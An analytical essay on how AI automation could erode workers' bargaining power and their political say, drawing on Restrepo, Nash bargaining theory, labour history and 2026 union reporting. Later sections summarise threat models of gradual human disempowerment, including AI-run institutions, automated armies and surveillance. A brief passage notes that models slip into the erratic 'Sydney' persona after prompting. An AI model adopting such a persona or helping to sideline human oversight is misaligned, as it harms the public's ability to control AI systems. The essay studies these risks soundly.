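# Bargaining power and the social contract after human labour becomes unnecessary

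## What is the social contract, and what would it mean for human labour to become unnecessary?

A social contract, in ordinary political use, is the settlement between the members of a society and those who rule it. It covers who pays which taxes, who can count on a pension or a hospital bed, who may vote or strike, and what people owe in return. It consists of statutes, budgets and habits rather than a signed agreement, and it changes as governments raise the retirement age, widen the vote, or cut a benefit and restore it when protests grow large enough. Most adults contribute mainly their work. Employers cannot produce without it, and governments collect much of their revenue from wages. If AI and robots came to do that work better and more cheaply, people would still want pensions, hospitals and a vote, but others would have one less reason to grant them. People disagree about how much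 that reason ever mattered.

Philosophers also use "social contract" to mean a hypothetical agreement. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked, each in a different way, what free people would agree to if no government yet existed, and John Rawls revived the method in the twentieth century. Such an agreement can show that a pension is fair, but it doesn't make anyone pay it. Real settlements can be terrible and still last. Serfdom, a set of rights, duties and dues between lords and peasants, lasted for centuries although free people would hardly have chosen it. Below, "social contract" on its own means the real settlement.

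### Wages, shares, jobs and need

People who worry about automation tend to conflate four conditions that can occur separately: falling wages, a falling labour share of income, mass unemployment, and production that no longer needs human labour.

Wages can fall when too many people apply for the available jobs, even if the economy would stop within a week without its workers. The labour share, which is the part of national income paid for work rather than earned from capital, can fall while wages rise. If national income grows from 100 to 1,000 and the wage bill grows from 60 to 90, workers earn 50 per cent more in total, but their share drops from 60 per cent to 9 per cent.

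Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the labour share to drop steeply once AI can handle every essential task, but they leave open whether unemployment would follow. That depends on how many people will work for any wage and on how quickly robots improve. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as one task still requires a human. In their model, the number of such jobs shrinks as automation spreads, and total labour income can fall too, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, so the pay of people still in work would not reveal the losses.

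Human labour is economically unnecessary when production can go on at full scale without it, even if some people still hold jobs. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), gives the clearest model of this. It assumes that computing power ("compute") keeps growing and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defined here as AI that, with robots, can do practically all paid human work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing (energy, food, logistics, policing, science), from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed quantity without limiting growth. He suggests that supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. In the model's long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

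The important change is in how people and machines combine to produce output. Before AGI, they multiply each other's output, so a crane without a driver lifts nothing. After AGI, their outputs only add together. In the simplest version, total output is A × (Q + c × H), where Q is the stock of compute, H the number of workers, c the compute it would take to replicate one worker, and A the output from one unit of compute. In a toy economy with 1,000 workers and both A and c set to 1, total output is Q + 1,000.

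| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Wage per person | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 100% | 0.1% |
| Output lost if half the workers stop | 50% | 0.05% |

Everyone has a job in both columns, at the same wage. But in the new economy, workers "would not be missed", as Restrepo puts it. If half of them walk out, the loss is 0.05 per cent, and a stock of compute that grows by 10 per cent a year makes up for it in about two days.

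Human labour would still have value after becoming unnecessary. Restrepo argues that each hour of human work still frees some compute for other uses, so somebody will pay for it. But people would no longer be able to do damage by stopping work, so they would lose much of their bargaining power, the ability to get better terms because refusing would hurt the other side.

Jobs might also outlast the need for them because people like having them. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if the offer rose to 120 per cent of it. That fraction was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Answers to a hypothetical offer are weak evidence of what people would do, and people who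 want to work still need someone willing to pay them. Still, because jobs could persist for this reason, a low unemployment rate would be a poor sign that production needed human labour.

### The dispute over wages and the labour share

If AGI arrives and there is enough compute to run it on a vast scale, production stops depending on people. Economists disagree about whether these conditions will ever be met and about what would follow if they were.

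People who expect wages to collapse argue that no employer pays a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so the cost of the machine puts a ceiling on pay. If that cost keeps falling, the ceiling can drop below the price of food and rent. They often cite horses, whose numbers fell sharply once engines could do their work.

Restrepo accepts the ceiling but argues that total wages would not fall, even as the labour share tends to zero. Suppose a small group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced there exactly as before. They would earn what they used to earn. If competitive markets already put everyone where they add most to output, workers outside the zone must on average earn at least as much, or moving into it would raise output. This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, it has to outbid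 data centres for them. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited, because AGI would help to expand the supply of both and because wages and rents taken together would rise in any case. But workers who own no land could still be worse off. Particular workers can also lose badly during the transition. If compute is plentiful and automation is limited only by how quickly AI learns each task, pay for an occupation drops suddenly when machines take over its last task.

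The usual reply to the pessimists is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the better one cannot do everything at once. An engineer may be faster than anyone on the assembly line, but working there would take time away from engineering, so a slower worker gets the job. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that AI will face the same trade-off, since its supply will never be infinite or free. On this view, workers have already experienced something similar. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and global trade put ordinary workers in competition with millions of more capable people, and ordinary incomes rose a great deal.

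Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but not what the task pays. Critics commenting on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that a person may always find some trade to make with the machines, but at a wage too low to live on. Tabarrok grants in a follow-up that nothing guarantees higher wages, but he expects them because people, unlike horses, can use new technology and also own the machines. Only some people own them, though, and his argument depends on how many do. Restrepo adds that a neat division of labour would not last. If machines did half the essential tasks and people did the other half, machine output would keep growing while human output did not. The human tasks would limit growth until it became worth using compute on them too, so people can keep a task to themselves only if growth does not depend on it.

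History looks better for the optimists. Tabarrok says workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of output for at least two hundred years, even though machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. Cheaper goods left households with money to spend on other things, new equipment made each worker more productive, and new kinds of work appeared. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) modelled this race between automation and new tasks. In their model, the two can keep pace along a stable path, but if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages, firms automate every task. Two centuries of stability are what we would expect on the stable path, but they are little evidence of whether AI will push the economy off it.

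The latest figures are also inconclusive. In August 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) that the American labour share had reached a record low, and quoted the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli on unusually high returns to capital. But Feroli's series rises sharply around the time of the pandemic, which is early for AI to be the cause. The economist Joel Prakken finds no decline in the labour share since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, "when correctly measured". Whoever is right, the economy would still collapse without its workers.

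Consumer demand is another reason for optimism. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that computation is so cheap that households spend very little on it, and many times more on housing, health care or restaurant meals. If AI makes most goods cheap in the same way, spending may shift towards whatever people still do in person. Top chess players, for example, still make a living even though programs play far better at trivial cost. Restrepo doubts that people strongly prefer human service in every field, since parents would probably accept a much better diagnosis for a sick child even if it lacked the human touch, but agrees that hospitality and live performance could stay in human hands. Having a job is still different from being needed, because a strike by chess players would not stop any factory.

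One objection is that human labour may never become unnecessary. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that movement and perception are harder for machines than reasoning. It combines cognitive and physical work in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula under which each input earns a fixed fraction of income in a competitive market. If even one essential physical task can never be automated, and people's labour therefore limits physical work, workers keep the whole fraction that belongs to physical work, however much compute grows. With a fraction of 0.3, they would receive 30 per cent of an economy a thousand times larger than today's. This result requires the barrier to be permanent, and it depends on the formula, since the share need not stay constant under other standard functions. Edhan and Hellman reach a milder result without a permanent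 barrier. In their model, labour income can stay substantial on the way to full automation, provided that AI raises people's productivity in the remaining tasks strongly enough and the wider economy grows in ways that favour them.

Restrepo and Tabarrok both expect people to go on working for pay, so the two camps disagree less about jobs than it seems. They disagree about labour's share of income. Most of the optimists' arguments, even if correct, show that people would still have jobs but not that anyone's work would be necessary.

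Restrepo's results also describe a limit without a date for reaching it, but estimates quoted in the same chapter suggest how far off it could be. A human brain is estimated to perform 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers together about 10^21. On those numbers, eight billion people have between eighty thousand and eight million times the computing capacity of the machines. The comparison is rough, because the estimate for computers dates from 2023 and many jobs may take far less than a brain's worth of compute. But it does mean that reaching the limit depends on growth in computing capacity as well as on the skill of the AI.

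### Where automation stands in late 2026

AI can now do a large minority of remote freelance projects to a standard that clients would accept. The Remote Labor Index, a test built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 real projects, from architecture to animation, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the best agent passed 2.5 per cent in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That same month, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Forecasts of full automation span decades. In the Forecasting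 Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of one after 2065. The survey's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, a price at which most employers would keep the person. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

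If human labour does one day become unnecessary, would the terms of the social contract be fixed from then on, or could the people living under them still change them? What is the difference between being owed a decent life and being able to demand one? Is political power just a form of economic power, so that people who lose their economic power must also lose their political power, or can votes, laws and organisation remain effective without it?

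## How does being needed turn into bargaining power?

Workers an employer needs can ask for more than workers it could easily do without, but how much more depends on what each side could do without the other. Economists' standard way of working this out comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two parties, such as an employer and a union, who can both gain by cooperating but want to divide the gain differently. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and neither will accept less than that. They are therefore bargaining over the surplus, the amount by which the total value of cooperating exceeds the two fallbacks added together.

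Nash assumed that both sides are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He then set three conditions for a solution: no other deal may leave both sides better off, parties in identical positions must get the same, and the choice must not change if some of the deals they passed over become impossible. Nash proved that the solution meeting these conditions is always the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If they are dividing money, and each extra unit is worth about as much to them as the last, they split the surplus equally.

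Let Y be what owners and workers produce together, m what the owners could produce with machines alone, and b what the workers would live on without a deal. If the workers get w, the owners get Y − w, and Nash's rule is to choose the w that maximises

(w − b) × (Y − w − m)

The two brackets always add up to Y − m − b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which for the workers is

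w = b + (Y − m − b)/2

Suppose joint output, Y, is 100, and workers would get b = 10 without a deal. If machines can produce nothing without people, m is 0, the surplus is 90, and workers get 55, which is 10 plus half the surplus. If machines alone could produce 60, the surplus shrinks to 30 and workers get 25. At m = 90 there is no surplus, and workers get only 10. Joint output and workers' skills are the same in all three cases, but the owners' loss from doing without workers, Y − m, falls from 100 to 10.

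Economic growth doesn't help workers if it raises total output (Y) and output without people (m) by the same amount. In the toy economy based on Restrepo's model, people add 1,000 to output both before and after AGI. If they bargained as one and had no fallback, they would get 500 in total in either case, but their share of output would drop from 50 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Workers lose outright if machines take over what people were producing, whereas their income stays the same as the economy grows if machines only add new output alongside it.

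### Leverage that doesn't come from production

The formula simplifies to w = (Y + b − m)/2, so workers can also gain by raising their own fallback (b) or lowering the owners' (m).

Nash's first paper assumed that neither party could affect the other without consent, so it left out the possibility that one side could worsen the other's fallback. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to such threats. Suppose machines can produce 90 alone, but workers can block roads and ports and so impose a loss of 30 on the owners if talks fail. The owners' fallback is now 60, and workers get 25 again, as they did when machines could produce only 60. The work itself no longer creates any surplus, so the owners give up the extra 15 only to avoid the blockade.

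Disruption usually hurts the people who carry it out as well, through lost pay, fines or prison. If it costs the owners L and the workers c, it changes the workers' pay by (L − c)/2.

| Joint output 100, workers' usual fallback 10 | Workers get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|
| Machines alone produce 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Machines alone produce 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Machines alone produce 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Machines produce 90; disruption costs owners 30 | 25 | 75 |
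| The same, and it costs workers 10 | 20 | 80 |
| The same, and it costs workers 30 | 10 | 90 |

A threat that hurts both sides equally gains nothing. Even a threat that hurts the owners more may not convince them, because carrying it out after talks fail would also make the workers poorer. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is a much smaller problem when the same parties bargain repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting. A union may accept a loss this year so that the employer believes its threats next year. Revolt is a harder case because people who fail may not get a second try.

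A better fallback is safer. With m at 60, raising the workers' fallback, b, from 10 to 30 lifts their pay from 25 to 35. With m at 90, the same increase makes any deal pointless, because the two sides would have 120 in total apart and only 100 together. Workers would then live on their 30, three times the 10 they would otherwise have had. How secure that income is depends on its source. They keep income from land or shares they own unless somebody takes it, but a state benefit is itself one of the terms of the social contract, so they would need some other leverage to defend it.

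*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) distinguishes the fallback a party lives on during a dispute from the one it could get by leaving for good. Income during the dispute helps a party get a larger share because it lets the party wait. An outside offer has no effect unless it beats the deal the party would get anyway. A seller who would get £60,000 for a house gains nothing from a rival bid of £59,000, because the threat to accept it is not credible.

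Applying this to automation changes the numbers a good deal. Suppose neither side earns anything during a dispute, and m is what the owners would get by permanently replacing their staff with machines. The two sides would start from 50 each. Machines that could produce 40 alone would have no effect on pay. At m = 60 workers would get 40, not 25, and at m = 90 they would get 10, as before. On this reading, pay could hold up through years of improving machines and then fall quickly, so steady wages would be weak evidence of how much bargaining power workers had left.

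Both sides can prepare for a dispute, the union by building up a strike fund and the employer by filling its warehouse. Muthoo's example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it took on the miners' union. Machines that keep producing through a strike serve the same purpose as a stockpile, except that a stockpile eventually runs out.

### Stopping together

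Most employees are easy to replace one at a time. When a cashier quits, the shop hires another and the owner loses almost nothing. If every cashier, driver and warehouse worker in the country stops on the same day, there is nobody left to hire. A union can therefore win terms for its members that none of them could win alone. (For groups of intermediate size, economists often use the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds to every possible group of the others.)

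Collective strikes are so effective because production depends on people and machines working together. Once their outputs simply add together, as in Restrepo's model after AGI, a general walkout reduces output by no more than the sum of the losses from each worker stopping alone, so even a union of all workers would have very little leverage.

In *Understanding Class* (2015), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguishes structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by forming unions, parties or works councils. Structural power can come from a tight labour market, where employers struggle to find replacements, or from a strategic position in a key industry. Automation threatens both sources directly, but it threatens associational power more slowly, since a party or union can survive for a time after its members' jobs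 have gone.

Wright also argues that strong unions can help employers. Employers do worse as workers begin to organise, but beyond some threshold they start to benefit, because well-organised workers can cooperate on training and will accept new technology if their jobs are secure. But most of these benefits depend on people's work, so a firm that can produce everything without people has little use for a more cooperative workforce.

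According to the forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, strikes get much of their power from the losses they cause, so they will weaken if withdrawing human labour barely reduces national production. That is right for a general strike, but total production is a poor guide to the bargaining power of smaller groups, because a few people in key positions can stop far more production than they contribute themselves.

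Coal miners were once in that position. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) describes how industrial countries came to depend on coal that left a small number of mines through a few railways, canals and ports. Miners could cut off fuel to distant factories and trains by striking, and they struck often. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries. In Germany, coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line on social policy and backing labour reforms. In March 1890, a strike by 260,000 mine workers in England and Wales nearly left the big factories of the north without fuel. Miners, dockers and railwaymen later formed a "triple alliance" that could shut down the whole coal supply chain.

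Mitchell argues that this threat helped push industrialists and their political allies into accepting welfare programmes and universal suffrage. That is hard to prove, because wars, elections and reform movements were pushing in the same direction during those decades, and some of the strikes failed. There is firmer evidence that the miners' position worried people in power, since governments spent heavily to get around it. After the Second World War, American planners sought to move Western Europe from coal to oil, and they justified diverting scarce steel and Marshall Plan money to a pipeline from Saudi Arabia partly by the need to weaken the miners. Producing oil takes fewer workers for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. If a strike closed one oilfield, tankers could load at another. Europe still needed energy as much as ever, but it no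 longer had to get it from the miners, so m in the formula had gone up.

Oil also had choke points. During the Iraqi uprising of 1948, workers shut down K3, a pumping station near the point where the pipelines to Haifa and Tripoli divided, and held it for two weeks. The company surrounded the station with machine guns and armoured cars and cut off the food supply. The strikers set out to march to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah, and their leaders went to prison. The workers could cause large losses by closing the station, but the company and the police could do them greater harm.

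A heavily automated economy would have choke points too, probably including power stations and ports. But people would have structural power from these only if they still ran them, and in Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all such bottleneck work.

### The Turing Trap

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson was early to apply this reasoning to AI and to extend it from pay to politics. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he contrasts automation, in which machines replace people, with augmentation, in which machines let people do things they could not do before. He argues that people remain indispensable when machines augment them and keep their bargaining power at work and in political decisions, but lose it when machines replace them. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a human, which Brynjolfsson thinks set researchers on the wrong goal.

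Part of the argument is that workers get bargaining power from what they know. No one person can know everything needed to run even a medium-sized company, and nobody can legally buy the contents of someone else's head. So firms have had to deal with many people who each know something useful, which has given each of them some say. Once that knowledge is in software, one owner can hold all of it.

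Brynjolfsson accepts that a fully automated economy could share its output widely, but adds that the recipients would be in a weak position to stop a later change that left them with little or nothing. He argues that they would be trapped, because wealth brings political power and people who have neither can't improve their situation. He compares this to free trade, where economists promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal as they gained power. One comparison is thin support for a claim about whole political systems, and the essay offers little more political evidence than a saying attributed to the American judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or concentrated wealth but not both.

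Brynjolfsson's example of successful augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of installing robot cashiers. A reply, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. The question matters because augmentation raises the value a workforce adds without making any one worker harder to replace. Better software may help a warehouse worker pack more parcels, but it would help a replacement just as much. To have bargaining power, augmented workers still need to be scarce or able to stop work together. The reply also doubts that the remaining human skills will last, and complains that talk of a trap obscures the possibility of democratic control over technology. Such control is possible if votes still have force after labour has lost its bargaining power, but Brynjolfsson doubts that they will.

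### Unions in 2026

American unions still have jobs to bargain over, but some of those jobs are disappearing in ways that are hard to strike against. A union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical staff at Yale University says the university's use of AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs, which it calls "passive automation" (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). If an employer leaves posts empty, no single event gives all the workers a reason to strike, and fewer of them remain each year.

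New recruits may be getting scarcer too. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) cites Stanford economists who found in payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent in just over a year. The data don't show how much of the fall AI caused. Paolo Natali, in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, argues that AI removes roles before the people in them come to see themselves as workers with common interests. Software developers had barely begun to organise, and the first certified union at a major American technology company dates from 2022. Natali concludes that displaced workers should own a share of the machines, which would give them a better fallback without trying to make them necessary again.

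Others want to use the leverage workers still have. In May, members of the New York Times Guild rallied outside the newspaper's offices for stronger protections against AI and better pay and health care. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, calls for organising that goes beyond labour law and the individual workplace. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need countervailing power as employers bring in AI. It is part of a series produced with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

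Yet Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that many unions see reasons to support the AI industry, despite predictions of widespread job losses. This makes sense for a union whose members the industry needs, because it can get good terms even while the same industry weakens a union of clerks. Much of this reporting comes from unions or from writers who sympathise with them, and none of it shows whether AI has already led to worse contracts.

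### What bargaining theory takes as given

Nash's formula assumes that two parties are already bargaining. Workers must first form a group that can bargain, which takes organisers, money and laws that allow it, and their differing interests may divide them, as they now divide American unions. The two sides also usually differ in how well they bargain. Muthoo points out that poor people are typically in more of a hurry to settle, so they tend to get less of the surplus.

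The formula also treats the fallbacks as fixed, although much of politics and business consists of changing them. Owners decide whether to buy the machines that raise m, and legislators decide whether to pay the benefits that raise b. When American planners chose oil over coal, they weakened the miners' position in a negotiation that was still years away.

If both sides had full information, there would be no strikes, because they would foresee the result and settle at once. Muthoo attributes real strikes partly to one side's lack of information. A union that can't see a firm's accounts has no reason to believe the firm can't afford to pay more, and holding out through a long strike is one costly way for the firm to prove it.

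Finally, the formula assumes that both sides keep to the deal. Owners who pay 25 because workers could cause them a loss of 30 have little reason to go on paying once workers can no longer cause that loss, unless a court or someone else can enforce the deal.

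## Why might people lose their say once their work is not needed?

Owners might keep paying people they no longer need if the government makes them. But governments also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and staff, and a government that got its revenue, defence and administration from machines would have less reason to keep its own promises. Three works from early 2025 apply this reasoning to whole societies.

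### Institutions that can run without people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But the paper puts more weight on these systems' dependence on people, without whom none of them has ever been able to run. A government that lets its workers starve loses its tax revenue and its army, even if nobody can vote against it. Every known large society has had this dependence, so its importance is easy to overlook.

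The argument is that people as a whole would lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none sought power. This would happen because companies, officials and consumers would each have good reasons to keep handing more decisions to AI.

People have economic influence mainly because they have money to spend, and most of them get it by working. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of American GDP, so companies mostly make what households want. If people lose their wages, companies will make what other buyers want. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers, since a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for workers, with no comparable obligations for software. And people who expect machines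 to take over a skill have less reason to learn it, which makes replacing them even more attractive.

People might remain comfortable, living on shares or benefits, while they direct less and less of the economy. The paper calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody finds it worthwhile to supply them. Restrepo's reassuring result about total wages is weakest in this second case.

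The state also needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and, for the most part, obey the law without being forced. If a government treats soldiers' families badly, the soldiers may stand aside while someone else overthrows it, and individual soldiers can refuse an order to shoot. Automated forces would remove both limits. Elections could continue, but politicians might depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A government would also lose less by taking away civil liberties than it does now. The paper's main real-world comparison is with oil states, where the government can ignore people because it doesn't need their taxes.

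Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is more speculative. It treats beliefs and customs as things that spread and compete, as organisms do. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI can invent and spread ideologies by itself, a harmful one no longer needs thriving human followers to survive. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. Later models were trained on stories about it, and some models from other companies now slip into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and is far from being a culture hostile to people. A more immediate worry is that governments could use AI to shape public beliefs, which would make it harder for people to organise.

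The three systems may fail to correct each other, because an industry can influence the government that regulates it. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. AI companies could similarly use their profits to win favourable laws, then use those laws to increase their profits.

Attempts to help people can also weaken their position. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and uses the money to pay everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but people now depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes, which gives it leverage over them. Asking the government to protect people from manipulative AI content carries a similar risk, because it would then have more control over what they read and believe.

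Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with humanity permanently powerless or extinct. They suggest ways to measure and slow the process but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Two reasons to invest in people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a simpler argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of online essays. They say that states, companies and other large organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt.

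The first reason explains much of what people receive today. A state that taxes incomes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools and roads and keeps the courts honest. Silicon Valley technology companies did their programmers' laundry because rivals might otherwise have hired them. After AGI, this spending would bring no return. Drago and Laine think a government would have no incentive to pay for schools once it no longer profited from an educated population, even though parents may well still prefer human teachers.

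They expect governments to get most of their revenue from taxes on companies instead. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They say that if this share climbs towards the share that oil states get from oil, the curse is taking hold. The corporate tax share is a useful indicator because it could rise well before anyone loses any rights. It can also mislead, since Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and looks after its people very well.

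A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might solve the problem in theory. Drago and Laine doubt that it would last, because a state that taxes its AI companies to fund the payments could fall behind a state that doesn't. They also doubt that businesses will always need ordinary customers. Governments want territory and rich people may want to settle Mars, and an economy could keep growing by serving such aims.

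They expect AI surveillance to detect nearly every plot against a regime and cheap armed drones to defeat an uprising. A regime that buys off protesters can also go back to repression later. They still think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, and point out that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. But they doubt that many countries could become like Norway in time.

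### The end of mutual dependence

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a worse outcome, which he treats as a small risk of catastrophe, not a forecast. He argues that throughout history, people with wealth and power have needed others to work for them. Even a feudal lord depended on peasants to grow his food, as well as on a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and he owed them protection in return.

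Carvalho contrasts this with a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. An AI system gets $100,000 and has to invent a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result. If it succeeds, the main person left in the business is the one who put up the money.

The rich might then withdraw from the rest of the economy. Suppose a family owns a car factory and spends the profits on food, cooks and cleaners. The government can tax the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow the food and do the housework, there are no sales or wages left to tax. The government could still tax the land and the factory themselves, but it would have to be strong enough to collect from people who need very little from it. Carvalho doubts that sympathy would make up for the lost taxes, because families who no longer deal with the rest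 of society may stop feeling that they belong to it.

When only a few companies have the best systems, they can overcharge businesses that have already replaced their staff, or threaten to cut off a whole country. Carvalho also considers a "no AI moat" scenario, in which AGI is cheap, nothing protects those companies from competitors, and even individuals can run AGI on their own computers. He thought this had become much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The leading companies would lose most of this power, although large profits might still go to a few firms selling AI applications.

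Cheap AI would not make the rich need workers again, and Carvalho says this part of his argument doesn't depend on how concentrated the AI industry is. Cheap AI might help people more directly if they could use it to support themselves, but they would also need land, energy and robots, which might not be cheap.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its details, the argument that these works share runs as follows:

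1. People have a say today largely because those who run states and companies need their work, taxes and military service. *(Empirical: a claim about history.)*
2. AI and robots will come to do practically all of this work more cheaply, including that of soldiers and officials. *(Empirical: a forecast.)*
3. Competition will push companies and states to replace people with them. *(Empirical: a forecast, which assumes that rivals won't agree to hold back.)*
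4. Rulers and owners provide only what pays them, in money or in security. *(Assumed.)*
5. Once people's work has no leverage, their votes, legal rights, property and protests won't be enough to make ignoring them costly. *(Partly empirical, but mostly assumed.)*
6. So people will lose their say, and whatever they still receive will depend on goodwill.

The word "largely" in the first premise matters because people who won their rights for several reasons might keep them after one of those reasons disappears. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, took a strong view in a later interview with Robert Wiblin, calling liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. Historians disagree about how much this explains why people got the vote.

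The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which comes in two versions. Drago and Laine's version is about motives. They argue that powerful organisations don't look after people out of kindness. Taken literally, this is too strong, since governments spend heavily on people who will never work again, though many of those people vote, so the spending may still benefit politicians. Kulveit and colleagues rely more on selection. They argue that some leaders may be generous, but those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't.

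The selection version can hold even if no one is selfish, but only if generosity is expensive. In the toy economy based on Restrepo's model, output after AGI is 1,001,000. Paying all 1,000 people twice their old wage would cost 2,000, or about 0.2 per cent of that output. Competition would have to be extremely fierce for a country to lose because of a handicap that small. The real cost could be much higher if people and data centres need the same land and energy, so a large economy doesn't guarantee that generosity would be cheap.

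Drago and Laine doubt that abundance would make rulers generous, because neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. Tensions between states have risen recently even though the world has never been richer. This is a fair reason not to assume generosity, but it doesn't show that competition would force rich rulers to be stingy.

They accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but think incentives eventually prevail. One of their historical examples comes from research by MacInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and power became centralised. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies of foot soldiers, after which power spread out and economic inequality fell. Such cases support the idea that new technology can change who has power, but they are much weaker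 evidence about whether a modern democracy would drop its pensions once it no longer needed workers, or how long that would take.

### The vote as a reply

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, had already disputed the fifth premise in a 2023 comment on *The benevolence of the butcher*. This forum post makes an earlier form of the same argument. It describes a scenario in which about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots, trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. The title alludes to Adam Smith's remark that the butcher provides our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. According to the post, a basic income paid out of AI profits would depend on benevolence.

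Christiano agreed that human labour would have no real economic value in the long run. But states collect taxes by threatening force, not by relying on companies' goodwill, and they could also own the machines themselves. In a democracy, the vote gives citizens formal power over the state, and he saw no reason why they must lose it along with their jobs. But he thought countries would need better ways to tax capital and stronger checks to ensure that an automated army answered to the voters.

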